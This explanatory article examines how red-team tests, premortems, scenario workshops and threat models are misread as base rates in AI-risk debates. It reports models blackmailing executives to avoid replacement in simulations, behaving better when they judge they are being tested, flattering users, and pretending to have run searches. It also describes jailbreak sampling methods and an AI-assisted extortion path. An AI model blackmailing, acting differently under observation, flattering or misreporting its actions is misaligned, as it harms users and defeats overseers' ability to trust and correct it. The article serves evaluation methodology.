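# How exercises that search for harm are misread as base rates in debates about AI risk

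## How does showing that a harm is possible differ from knowing how often it happens?

Research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) produces claims that a system can cause some harm and claims about how often it does. People easily confuse the two when they share a number. In *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study, the AI company Anthropic put its own and other firms' models into fictional offices, and one model resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs of a test. People who restate this as "the model resorts to blackmail 96% of the time" are making a claim about how the model behaves wherever people use it. The study does not support that claim, and Anthropic knew of no such blackmail outside a simulation when it published the number.

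Much of the evidence in debates about AI risk comes from harm-foregrounding exercises, which are procedures that tell participants to look for, assume or construct a bad outcome. Four kinds are common. In red teaming, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, a group of evaluators searches a system for vulnerabilities, limitations and ways it could be misused. In a premortem, team members suppose that their plan has already failed and write down why. In a scenario workshop, participants describe ways the future might unfold, usually including some that end badly. In a threat-model elicitation, experts set out who or what could cause a harm, what defences stand in the way and what steps would lead to the harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI companies' safety policies, calls for companies to lay out these steps as a causal pathway.

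Exercises that search for harm deliberately skip uneventful cases, as crash tests do. When a carmaker drives ten cars into a wall, all ten are wrecked. Engineers learn from this how the bodywork folds, but they can't use it to estimate how many drivers hit walls.

The participants can establish a possibility claim, meaning that a harm can occur under some stated conditions, but not how often it does. The psychologist Mook defended findings of this sort in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), against critics who thought laboratory experiments too artificial to generalise to life. Mook answered that many experimenters never intend to generalise, and that an artificial finding can be interesting because it shows "what can occur, even if it rarely does". Anthropic takes much the same view of its own simulations. In a 2026 follow-up, it describes four more kinds of failure as "early warning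 signs" and states that they are not real-world incidents.

A possibility claim can be enough to act on. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026), a paper on how companies test AI products, gives the example of a model that provides usable help with building a chemical weapon. One verified instance may justify restricting access, and a failure rate would add little. Such evidence can also be strong on its own terms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how far a single result should move someone who doubts that a model can produce a certain harmful output at all. If the testing procedure raises a false alarm one time in 100, then on Kaur's formula a reproduced harmful output multiplies the odds that the model can do it by 100. (Kaur works at the research lab of a security vendor, though the arithmetic does not depend on that.)

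### Rates and the populations behind them

A base rate is how often an event occurs in a defined population of cases, called the reference class, before anyone knows anything particular about one case. An analyst estimating the chance that a given flight will crash gets different answers by counting flights by all aircraft, by aircraft of the same make, or by this airline over the past ten years, and the flight belongs to all three classes. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that this problem also applies to people who do not think of probability as a frequency.

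Claims about AI risk should therefore state the conditions of use they cover. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) illustrates this with self-driving cars. If a car has driven safely in certain weather on certain roads, its maker has evidence about those conditions but needs more to support a wider claim.

A test rate is the share of runs of a designed test in which a behaviour appeared, so its reference class is the runs of that test. A real-world rate is the share of ordinary uses of a system in which the behaviour appears. OpenAI researchers have measured some real-world rates. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports "calculator hacking" in about 35 of every 100,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had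 run a search. Even this rate has a fairly narrow reference class, because the team left out Enterprise accounts, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

Capability is what a model is able to do, and propensity is what it tends to do in given conditions. Nearly any current language model is capable of writing a blackmail letter and will do so for a novelist who wants one. Its propensity to blackmail is how likely it is to send such a letter unasked in a particular situation, such as when it has been reading an executive's emails. The real-world rate is how often this happens across everything people use the model for, and it depends on who uses the model and where as much as on the model itself.

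*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is able to assign staff to tasks well, but assigns them badly because it favours one age group or gender. A test of its ability alone would miss the problem. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to consider a model's propensities, such as a tendency to make things up, and its affordances (roughly, what its surroundings allow it to do), as well as its capabilities.

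### What a test leaves out

A short formula shows how these quantities fit together. Let H stand for the harmful behaviour occurring in one session with a model. Let s stand for a setup, meaning everything about the session that could affect the behaviour: the instructions, the tools, the documents in view, the pressure on the model. If every session falls under exactly one setup, then

P(H) = Σ P(s) × P(H | s), summed over all setups s.

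P(s) is the share of sessions in which setup s arises, and P(H | s) is the share of those sessions in which the harm occurs. Multiplying the two gives the setup's contribution to P(H), the real-world rate, which is the sum of the contributions from all setups. Someone asking about capability wants to know whether P(H | s) is above zero for any setup, while someone asking about propensity wants to know how it varies across setups.

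A tester who builds one setup and runs it 100 times can estimate P(H | s), the probability of harm in that setup, but usually learns nothing about P(s), the probability that the setup arises. If 96 of 100 independent runs produce the harm, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 90% to 98%. Ten thousand more runs would make that range very narrow, but the tester still wouldn't know how often the setup arises. The rate of harm also depends heavily on the setup. Claude Opus 4, the model that produced the 96% figure, blackmailed in 86% of runs when Anthropic kept the threat of replacement but removed the conflict over goals. With both present and an added instruction against such behaviour, it blackmailed in 37% of runs. With neither present, it never did.

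Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model does harm in 96% of the runs of a test, and that people hold 100 million sessions a day with it. If a real situation just like the test arises once in ten million sessions, it comes up ten times a day and leads to 9.6 harmful sessions. If it arises once in a thousand sessions, it comes up 100,000 times a day and leads to 96,000 harmful sessions. The amount of harm differs by a factor of 10,000, even though the test rate is the same.

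| Setup (all numbers invented) | Share of sessions, P(s) | Harm rate within the setup, P(H \| s) | Harmful sessions per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested situation, if very rare | 1 in 10,000,000 | 96% | 9.6 |
| The tested situation, if fairly common | 1 in 1,000 | 96% | 96,000 |
| A dull situation that nobody tested | 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 100 |

The last row is there because models always run in situations other than the tested one. If the tested situation is very rare, the ordinary one causes about ten times as much harm, even though the model misbehaves in only one in 10,000 ordinary sessions. Completely fixing the failure found in the test would reduce the daily total from about 110 to 100.

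Some evaluators test many setups and report an average. Whoever assembled the test determines how much each setup counts toward that average. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object to single propensity scores because the score shifts with the mix of situations in the benchmark. Chouldechova and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make a similar argument about attack success rates, which measure how often attempts to make a system misbehave succeed. They argue that such a rate estimates something definite only relative to a threat model, which describes the attacker and specifies how often each kind of attack occurs.

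The real-world rate of harm, P(H), is a weighted average over all setups, so it can be higher or lower than the rate in any one of them, even one designed to provoke harm. The possibility that it is higher hardly matters when the test rate is 96%, since nobody expects the real-world rate to exceed that. It matters a good deal when the test rate is 2% or zero, because the testers may have picked a situation in which the model happens to behave well.

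A simulation also differs from the situation it imitates, and a model may notice. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test evaluation awareness. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that if a model acts on this awareness, its test results could have no bearing on its behaviour in deployment. In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to work out first whether it was in an evaluation. The model blackmailed in 6.5% of the runs in which it concluded that it was, and in 55.1% of those in which it concluded that the situation was real. Anthropic concedes that what a model writes about its beliefs is weak evidence of what drives its behaviour, but the gap is large and suggests that the test rate could be too low even for a real case of the same situation.

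The only safe lower bound on P(H) is the tested setup's own contribution, P(s) × P(H | s), which could be close to zero if P(s) is unknown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which more than 100 scientists and officials discussed, uses "lower bound" in a different sense. According to the document, the worst behaviours that evaluators find are a lower bound on the worst a model could do. This is a bound on severity and doesn't show how often the harm happens. As an everyday example of a missed problem, the document cites OpenAI's evaluations in April 2025, which failed to catch that GPT-4o had become excessively flattering, to the point of affirming some users in unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

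### Two errors about the missing number

When P(s) is unknown, people tend to assume a value for it without noticing. One error is *reading a possibility as a frequency*. Anyone who takes the 96% as the rate of blackmail in daily use has in effect set P(s) to 1, as though every session were the test. A small change of denominator can lead to this error. The Jerusalem Post wrote of misconduct in as many as 96% of "tested scenarios", where Anthropic had counted 100 runs of a single scenario. Without the word "tested", the sentence would read as a claim about the world outside the test.

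The opposite error is *reading an artificial test as proof of rarity*. A critic observes, often correctly, that the setup was contrived and concludes that there is little to worry about. The critic is treating P(s) as close to zero for the tested setup and, without further argument, for every setup that resembles it. Anthropic thought its exact scenarios were unlikely to occur in the real world, but it expected similar ones to become more likely as companies deploy AI systems more widely and for more purposes. P(s) can rise in this way even if the model stays the same.

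People also make this error about clean results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that a red team's failure to find a risk does not imply that the risk is low, and calculations for rare harms support this. A model that misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000 has about a 59% chance of passing 520 prompts in a row, the size of a well-known public test set. Kaur calculates that this result should lower the odds that the failure rate is one in 1,000, rather than one in 2,000, by only about a quarter. The same result would be strong evidence against a more common harm, such as one that occurs on one prompt in 100.

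Rare failures matter when a model is widely used. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may give only safe answers in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Even a sample of real conversations can be too small to show such failures. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to find a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million, though it would occur about ten times a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations.

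## What do premortems, scenario workshops and threat-model elicitations produce?

Participants in a premortem, scenario workshop or threat-model elicitation produce the output from what they know and can imagine, so it depends on who takes part and how long they have. Unlike red-teamers, they don't have to run the AI system and record what it does.

### Premortems

The psychologist Gary Klein was using premortems before his short Harvard Business Review article, *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), made the method widely known. In a blog post for the research organisation MITRE, McDermott (2023) recalls Klein turning a project's kickoff meeting into a premortem about twenty years before the post.

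In a premortem, the leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that the project has "failed spectacularly". Everyone spends a few minutes independently writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally be too polite to mention. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until all the reasons have been recorded. Afterwards the manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan. In a training sheet from Klein's 2003 book, used in the National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, the leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and see a "complete, total, embarrassing disaster", but not its cause.

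In a premortem, the leader announces at the start that the plan has failed, so people with doubts don't have to argue that it might, which can look disloyal in an ordinary planning meeting. Klein describes a project to give military air-campaign planners new algorithms. One team member sat silently through a long kickoff meeting, then used the premortem to point out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops in the field. The developers already had a faster version, which they had been reluctant to mention.

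These exercises typically produce a list. *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System*, by Bettin, Steelman and colleagues, includes two complete ones. Their six-person team was designing a scheme in which libraries would lend tablets to people new to computers so they could video call a tutor. In about an hour and a half, the team held one premortem on the tutoring session, which yielded 17 failures, and another on borrowing and returning the device, which yielded 13. The second list includes both a lost charger and the loss of or damage to the entire fleet of devices, but doesn't indicate which is more likely. The team also counted by show of hands who else had thought of each failure, but this measures how many of the six had the same idea, not how likely the failure is.

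Bettin and colleagues regard it as an advantage that premortems don't estimate likelihoods, because a team that assumes failure doesn't spend time arguing about how likely it is. They also caution that a premortem doesn't guarantee a complete list of reasons a plan could fail, and that in high-hazard fields it should supplement more deliberate methods. A short list is therefore poor evidence that a plan is safe.

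A long list of problems from a premortem is poor evidence that a plan is bad. In *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, Miller and Rosenblum (2017) recommend the technique for American national security strategy but worry about how opponents would use the results. They imagine an official telling the Secretary that the strategy is obviously flawed because "we found a dozen major problems in no more than an hour". They also fear leaks to the press or Congress, so they propose holding premortems quietly, within a trusted group, and keeping no written record.

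Miller led a red team that reviewed a couple of dozen military concepts between 2002 and 2007, and the team learned something new from a premortem every time. If premortems produce a list of problems for good and bad plans alike, having a list doesn't help anyone tell the plans apart. The particular problems on it might help, once somebody has checked how serious and how likely they are.

By itself, a premortem shows at most that people who know the plan can describe a plausible way for it to fail. A red team can show more, because a harmful output that testers have reproduced has at least happened, whereas a failure listed in a premortem may be impossible. A listed failure can still be worth acting on. Salgin, Calzo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, asked clinical staff at a San Diego health provider to imagine that a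 new procedure for helping patients stop smoking had failed. The staff listed 28 failures and 19 solutions, and the researchers built 16 of the solutions into the procedure without needing to know how often any of the failures would occur.

Some facilitators also ask the team to rate likelihood. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Premortem* has participants score each failure from 1 to 10 for likelihood and for impact, then add the two scores. This helps a team decide what to discuss first, but a likelihood score of 7 is not a probability of 70%, because nobody has defined what a 7 means. Adding the scores also gives a near-certain nuisance (10 plus 1) the same total as a catastrophe that the team considers very unlikely (1 plus 10).

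### What the premortem experiments measured

Advocates of the premortem often cite a figure of 30%. In the 2007 article, Klein reported that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", and credited the finding to a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Collins, in *The premortem*, found that this claim doesn't match the experiment. People who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might occur. The researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good, so their results don't support the word "correctly".

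The claim changed as others repeated it. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) stays close to Klein's version and describes a 30% gain in the ability to identify reasons. Salgin and colleagues write that the technique improved the accuracy of identifying future outcomes by 30%, which turns a finding about explaining events into one about predicting them. The Alliance for Decision Education says that people who imagine an event has already occurred have "a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes", which turns an increase in the number of reasons listed into a probability of being right. All these texts cite the 1989 experiment and give the same number, but they differ on what it measures. People make a similar change when they repeat the 96% from Anthropic's blackmail test as a rate for everyday use.

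Later experiments mostly measured confidence. Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic under five conditions, including a premortem, listing pros and cons, and listing cons only. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence in the plan by about twice as much as either kind of list. Confidence also rose most in the premortem group when the students then proposed solutions. The researchers attributed the initial drop to the fact that a premortem treats failure as certain and directs attention to reasons for it.

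All the students assessed the same plan, so its chance of working was the same in every group. The extra loss of confidence came from the exercise. That loss may well be useful, since planners tend to be overconfident, but a team's low confidence after a premortem doesn't measure how likely its plan is to fail. Confidence ratings alone also can't show whether the students ended up closer to the truth.

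Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found the same pattern on a smaller scale. They showed 53 students a plan for dealing with a security breach at their university, and those who imagined its failure lost more confidence than those who imagined its success or did an unrelated task. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, reports four studies in which 2,345 participants predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem reduced confidence, but it also led people to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and they did no more than others to improve their results. The participants were considering their own individual performance, so the finding may not apply to teams. If it does, premortem lists will contain too many external causes and too few of the team's own mistakes.

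The best evidence that premortems produce better lists comes from an experiment that checked the lists against problems that had actually occurred. Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. The plan was based on a real project that had run into problems its planners missed. Collins reports that, compared with teams that brainstormed in the usual way, the premortem teams were better at finding those problems and found more risks that a panel of senior faculty judged both creative and plausible.

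### Scenario workshops

Scenario planning grew out of work on war between nuclear powers, which had no base rate because it had never happened. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, wrote imagined sequences of events to think through how a nuclear war might start and proceed. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener explained that such sequences were hypothetical and drew attention to causes and to the points where someone could decide differently.

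The oil company Shell took up the method around 1970. Pierre Wack and other planners there presented managers with a future in which oil-producing countries held back supply and prices jumped, and in 1973 something very similar happened. Wack wrote in the Harvard Business Review in 1985 that the scenarios were valuable because they made managers question their assumptions about how the oil market worked, although people often tell the story as a successful prediction. Shell still publishes its scenarios with a notice that they are not forecasts.

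A common form of scenario workshop follows *The Art of the Long View* (1991) by Peter Schwartz, who ran scenario planning at Shell in the 1980s. Participants start from a decision they have to make and list the forces that could affect it. They rank them by importance and uncertainty, then choose two that rank high on both. Combining two opposite outcomes for each force gives four possible worlds. For each world, participants write a story of how it came about, consider how their decision would turn out, and list early signs that events were heading that way.

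In a scenario workshop, the facilitator introduces the bad outcome by assigning a group an unpleasant future. The group must assume that this future has arrived and explain how it came about. The finished story supports the claim that, as far as the participants know, events could unfold this way, and that the decision being tested would then turn out well or badly. For example, an organisation can learn that its plan depends on cheap oil, but not how long oil will stay cheap.

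Four scenarios don't have a 25% chance each, although a diagram with four boxes may suggest it. Adding detail makes a scenario less likely. If a scenario contains ten developments, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a chance of about 11%. Its vividness may make it seem much more likely, an effect psychologists have studied in experiments.

Scenario planners have long disagreed about whether to assign probabilities to their scenarios, and climate researchers debated the question publicly. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 scenarios for future greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say which were more likely. The following year, the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in Nature that governments can't decide how much to spend on avoiding a danger without some idea of its likelihood. If experts didn't estimate the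 probabilities, he argued, users would make up their own and do it less well.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that future emissions depend on choices people have not yet made. There is no repeated experiment from which to calculate a frequency, so giving a probability would suggest knowledge that nobody has. Schwartz worried, more practically, that managers who hear that one scenario is the most probable will prepare for that one and ignore the rest, making the exercise pointless.

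Later events gave some support to Schneider's prediction that people would assume probabilities if scenarios came without them. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in Nature in 2020 that researchers and journalists were presenting RCP8.5, a very high emissions scenario, as "business as usual", meaning what would happen without further climate policy. Its designers had meant it as a high-end case.

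Grübler and Nakicenovic still have a point about detailed narratives. Asking for the probability of one makes little sense, because the future will certainly differ from it in some detail. But experts can estimate the probability that emissions in 2050 will exceed a stated amount, because emissions are a defined quantity that can eventually be measured. An organisation can leave probabilities out of its scenarios and ask for such estimates separately.

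### Threat models and expert probabilities

Threat modelling separates these two jobs more clearly. It comes largely from computer security, where Bruce Schneier popularised one form of it, the attack tree, in 1999. The analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top, such as opening a safe, and below it the ways to reach that goal, such as picking the lock or learning the combination. The analyst then breaks each of these down into steps that an attacker could carry out directly. The analyst starts from the bad outcome, assumes that someone wants to bring it about, and works out what would have to happen for them to succeed.

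A threat model of AI misuse might follow a novice who wants to extort money from a company. The novice has to get a model's help despite its safeguards, produce working malicious software, get it into the company's network, avoid detection and collect the payment. The finished threat model lists such paths and the defences against each. At most, it can support the claim that a path is open, meaning that no defence the analysts know of would reliably block it. Defenders can use this immediately. But nobody may ever try that path, and the number of paths listed depends partly on how long the analysts worked.

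Estimating how often the harm will happen takes a further step. For a path with n steps,

P(success per attempt) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step n | all earlier steps).

Multiplying the result by the number of attempts in a year gives the expected number of successes in that year. Each of these quantities has to be estimated, and small disagreements grow when the estimates are multiplied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one expert gives each of the five steps in the extortion example a 30% chance and another gives each a 70% chance. The whole path then has a 0.24% chance according to the first expert and about a 17% chance according to the second. Their estimates differ by a factor of little more than two on each step, but by a factor of about 70 for the whole path.

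One way to handle such disagreement is to find out which experts give reliable probabilities. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a procedure for this called the classical model, and sets out its mathematics in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (2022). Each expert answers the study's main questions and also some calibration questions, usually about ten. These are about quantities in the expert's field whose true values the analyst knows, or will soon know, but the expert does not. For example, a security expert might estimate how many ransomware attacks a certain agency recorded last year.

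The expert answers each question with five numbers. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the first number, and a 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance that it lies below the second, third, fourth and fifth. These numbers divide the possible answers into six intervals. If the expert's probabilities are accurate, the truth should fall into these intervals 5%, 20%, 25%, 25%, 20% and 5% of the time. The table shows how two invented experts might do on ten questions.

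| Where the true value fell | Expected in 10 questions | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 5% to 25% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 25% to 50% | 2.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 75% to 95% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |

Expert B was 90% sure of ranges that missed the true value six times out of ten. Cooke compares the share s of true values that fall in each interval with the expected share p, using the statistic 2N Σ s ln(s/p), where N is the number of questions. The statistical accuracy score is the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were right would do at least this badly by chance. The score is about 0.82 for expert A and 0.01 for expert B.

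Cooke scores the whole set of answers together because scoring them one at a time can hide large errors. If someone gives each of 100 coin tosses a 50% chance of heads, their item-by-item scores add up to the same total whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times.

A second score, for information, rewards narrow ranges, since very wide ranges are of little help. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of less than three, while accuracy scores can differ by several orders of magnitude, so the weights depend mostly on accuracy. Even if expert B's information score were three times as high as expert A's, A would have about 96% of the weight between them. The analyst then uses these weights to combine the experts' answers to the questions the study set out to answer.

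Cooke acknowledges that ten calibration questions can reveal only large differences between experts, and that expert judgement is a poor guide to the extremes of a distribution, where rare catastrophes lie. The calibration questions also have to resemble the questions being studied. An expert who makes good estimates about past ransomware attacks may make poor ones about attacks that use AI models that don't exist yet.

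Researchers have begun to collect probabilities for AI misuse, though usually without weighting the experts in this way. In a 2025 pilot study, Malcolm Murray and colleagues gave experts information from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges for AI models, and asked them to use it to estimate probabilities for a cyberattack scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

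The median expert put that chance at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% assuming an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and fell back to 0.4% with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. These figures estimate a defined quantity under stated conditions, which a list of ways to misuse a model could not do. The medians alone don't show how far the experts disagreed.

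Nobody can yet check the 0.3%, but another of the experts' forecasts appears to have been wrong. Most of them expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030. Tests that the institute ran with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio indicated that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. In Cooke's procedure this would count as one calibration question, and a panel that misses one badly can still deserve some weight.

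## What does a percentage from an AI red-team test measure?

A percentage from a red-team test is the share of runs that a judge scored as harmful. To get it, testers first choose a harm, build a setup in which it could happen, and usually revise the setup until it does. They also decide what counts as one run and who or what will judge it. Each of these choices can change the percentage, even if the model stays the same.

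*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic. The company paid 324 crowdworkers to hold conversations with its language models and "make the AI behave badly". After each conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The workers made 38,961 attacks and reported success in about 35% of them.

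The chat window helped the workers by showing them two responses from the model at each turn and asking them to pick the more harmful one. This gave them two chances per turn to catch bad behaviour instead of one. As an invented example, suppose each response independently has a 10% chance of being harmful. Over four turns, a worker who sees one response at a time has a 34% chance of getting at least one harmful response, compared with 57% for a worker who sees two at a time.

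The 35% also depended on which models were attacked. About 46% of the attacks went to a single model, because the researchers wanted its conversations as training data. The overall figure would have been lower if they had sent more attacks to the models that drafted 16 responses and showed only the least harmful ones, since those models were the hardest to attack. The figure also depended on who made the attacks. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, and a few of them reused a template that asked for insulting words beginning with different letters.

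The researchers let the workers decide what counted as "harmful". When three other people rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, their ratings often differed from the workers' and from each other's. Agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and it rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. The attacks were still useful as examples, and Anthropic used them to train safer models. But the 35% describes only the results these workers got with this chat window and this mix of models.

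### Searching for a setup that works

Ganguli's crowdworkers improvised, but people who test AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) more often write a scenario, run it, read what the model did and rewrite the scenario. This is a sensible way to find failures to study, but it means that a published percentage often comes from one of many setups, which the testers may have kept because the result was striking.

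Chance alone can make such a setup look bad. Suppose that testers build 200 setups and run each one 20 times, and that the model misbehaves 5% of the time in all of them. On average, a setup produces one hit. The chance that a particular setup produces four or more is about 1.6%, so the chance that at least one of the 200 does is

1 − (1 − 0.016)^200 ≈ 0.96.

The testers are almost certain to find a setup with an observed rate of 20% or more, at least four times the true rate of 5%. A standard 95% interval for 4 hits in 20 runs extends from 8% to 42%, which excludes the true rate because the formula assumes that nobody picked the setup for its result. To correct for this, the testers can run the chosen setup another 20 times and report only the new runs. In this example, they would get one hit on average.

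New runs don't correct for another kind of selection, the choice of setup. The rate of misbehavior varies between setups, and testers who search hard may find one in which the model really does misbehave 90% of the time. More runs of that setup will confirm the 90%, although the setup may be far from typical.

### What counts as one attempt

Even with a fixed setup, testers have to decide what to count. Chouldechova and colleagues, in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the term "attack success rate" is misleading, because researchers usually count goals rather than attacks. A goal is a harmful request, such as a request for help with a phishing website. Many researchers try each request repeatedly and count it as a success if any try works. If a single try works with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

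1 − (1 − p)^K.

A request that works 1% of the time has about a 39% chance of working at least once in 50 tries, and about a 98% chance in 392 tries.

The figure of 392 comes from one of their examples. Another team compared two jailbreaks, or methods for bypassing a model's safeguards, on Meta's Llama 2 and reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for the rival. Its own method varied the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words. For each request, the team collected 392 responses, had a scoring model select the most promising one, and counted a success if a judge considered that one harmful. The rival method, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request, got one response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this comparison to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for the other.

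They then tested the effect of repetition without any jailbreak. They sent each of 160 plain requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times, with randomness set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, the best had reached 88% on that model, although with a slightly different judge.

From cases like these, Chouldechova and colleagues derive two conditions that are together enough for a meaningful comparison. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and they must do so accurately (measurement validity). Comparing the 89% with the 31% fails the first condition. The 160 requests illustrate poor validity. They include one for tips on using adult dating apps, and of the ten filed under political activities, the team considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. The researchers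 who wrote the requests had reported a success rate of over 80% in that category for two OpenAI models and took it as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards, but much of that figure may come from models answering acceptable requests.

A real attacker might try 392 times, since trying again takes almost no effort, and the best-of-392 rate would then be the relevant one. Using that rate is consistent with the argument if the testers specify such an attacker in advance and give the rival method the same number of tries. The argument doesn't apply to red teaming that serves only as an "existence proof", where nobody compares rates.

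In tests of agents, the percentage can also depend on how researchers score a run that contains several attempts. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, one AI model tests another. If the tested model refuses or remarks that this looks like a test, the testing model can rewind the conversation and try something else, so a single run may contain several branches. Suppose a run has three branches and the behaviour appears only in the first. The run scores 100% if any branch counts, 0% if only the last one counts, and 33% if the branches are averaged. The institute's researchers therefore calculated all three scores.

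### Who judges the runs

Judges make mistakes, and their mistakes do not simply cancel out. If α is the true share of harmful responses, the reported rate will on average be

(share of harmful responses the judge catches) × α + (share of harmless responses it flags) × (1 − α).

Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 5% of harmless ones. If half of the responses are harmful, the measured rate is 47.5%, which is close to the true rate. If 2% are harmful, the measured rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and most of the flagged responses are harmless. A judge that is accurate enough to measure common failures can therefore greatly overstate the rate of rare ones.

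Researchers often don't specify what the judge should look for. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the automated judge. Different definitions can lead to different verdicts in odd cases. When asked for fake news, one model wrote an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and noted that it was false. A judge that searches for refusal phrases finds none and counts the attack as successful, whereas a person may see nothing harmful.

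The team also ran eight automated judges on the same set of responses, and one author labelled those responses by hand. The table shows the results for two of the judges on 520 responses from each of two Llama models, all produced with the same attack.

| Who scored the responses | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
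| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The two models are about equally vulnerable according to the human labels. A researcher who used only the HarmBench classifier might report that Llama 3 is safer, and one who used only OpenAI Moderation might report the opposite. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the annotator considered harmless. Nearly all of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool is given only the response, and it flags the mention of a bomb even in a refusal.

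A judge can get the total roughly right even when it flags mostly different responses from a human annotator. Across both models, OpenAI Moderation flagged 58 responses (5.6%) and the annotator flagged 48 (4.6%), but only 13 responses were on both lists. The human labels come from one person, and someone else might have applied a different standard, but no reasonable standard would count refusals as successful attacks.

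The percentage also depends on which scores count as a success. One judge rated responses from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

Other comparisons with human labels are no more reassuring. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tests three general-purpose models as judges of 596 responses. When they flagged a response they were usually right, but the share of harmful responses they caught ranged from 6% to 65%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares specialised judges with 6,642 human labels and finds them only slightly better than chance on average. The sample was hard because it contained only responses that another automated judge had already flagged.

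Attacks that rely on many tries also give a judge many chances to be wrong. One common attack generates up to 10,000 responses to one request. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, it will report about ten successes in 10,000 responses even if none of them is harmful.

Judging an agent is harder still, because testers often want to know whether it acted secretly and on purpose. An automatic detector can err in either direction. If a scenario gives the model an empty file to fill in, a detector that records sabotage whenever required entries are missing will do so on the first turn, before the model has done anything. A detector that looks only for secret actions will give the same score to a model that openly objects to a harmful plan and to one that ignores the plan, a difference most people would want to know about.

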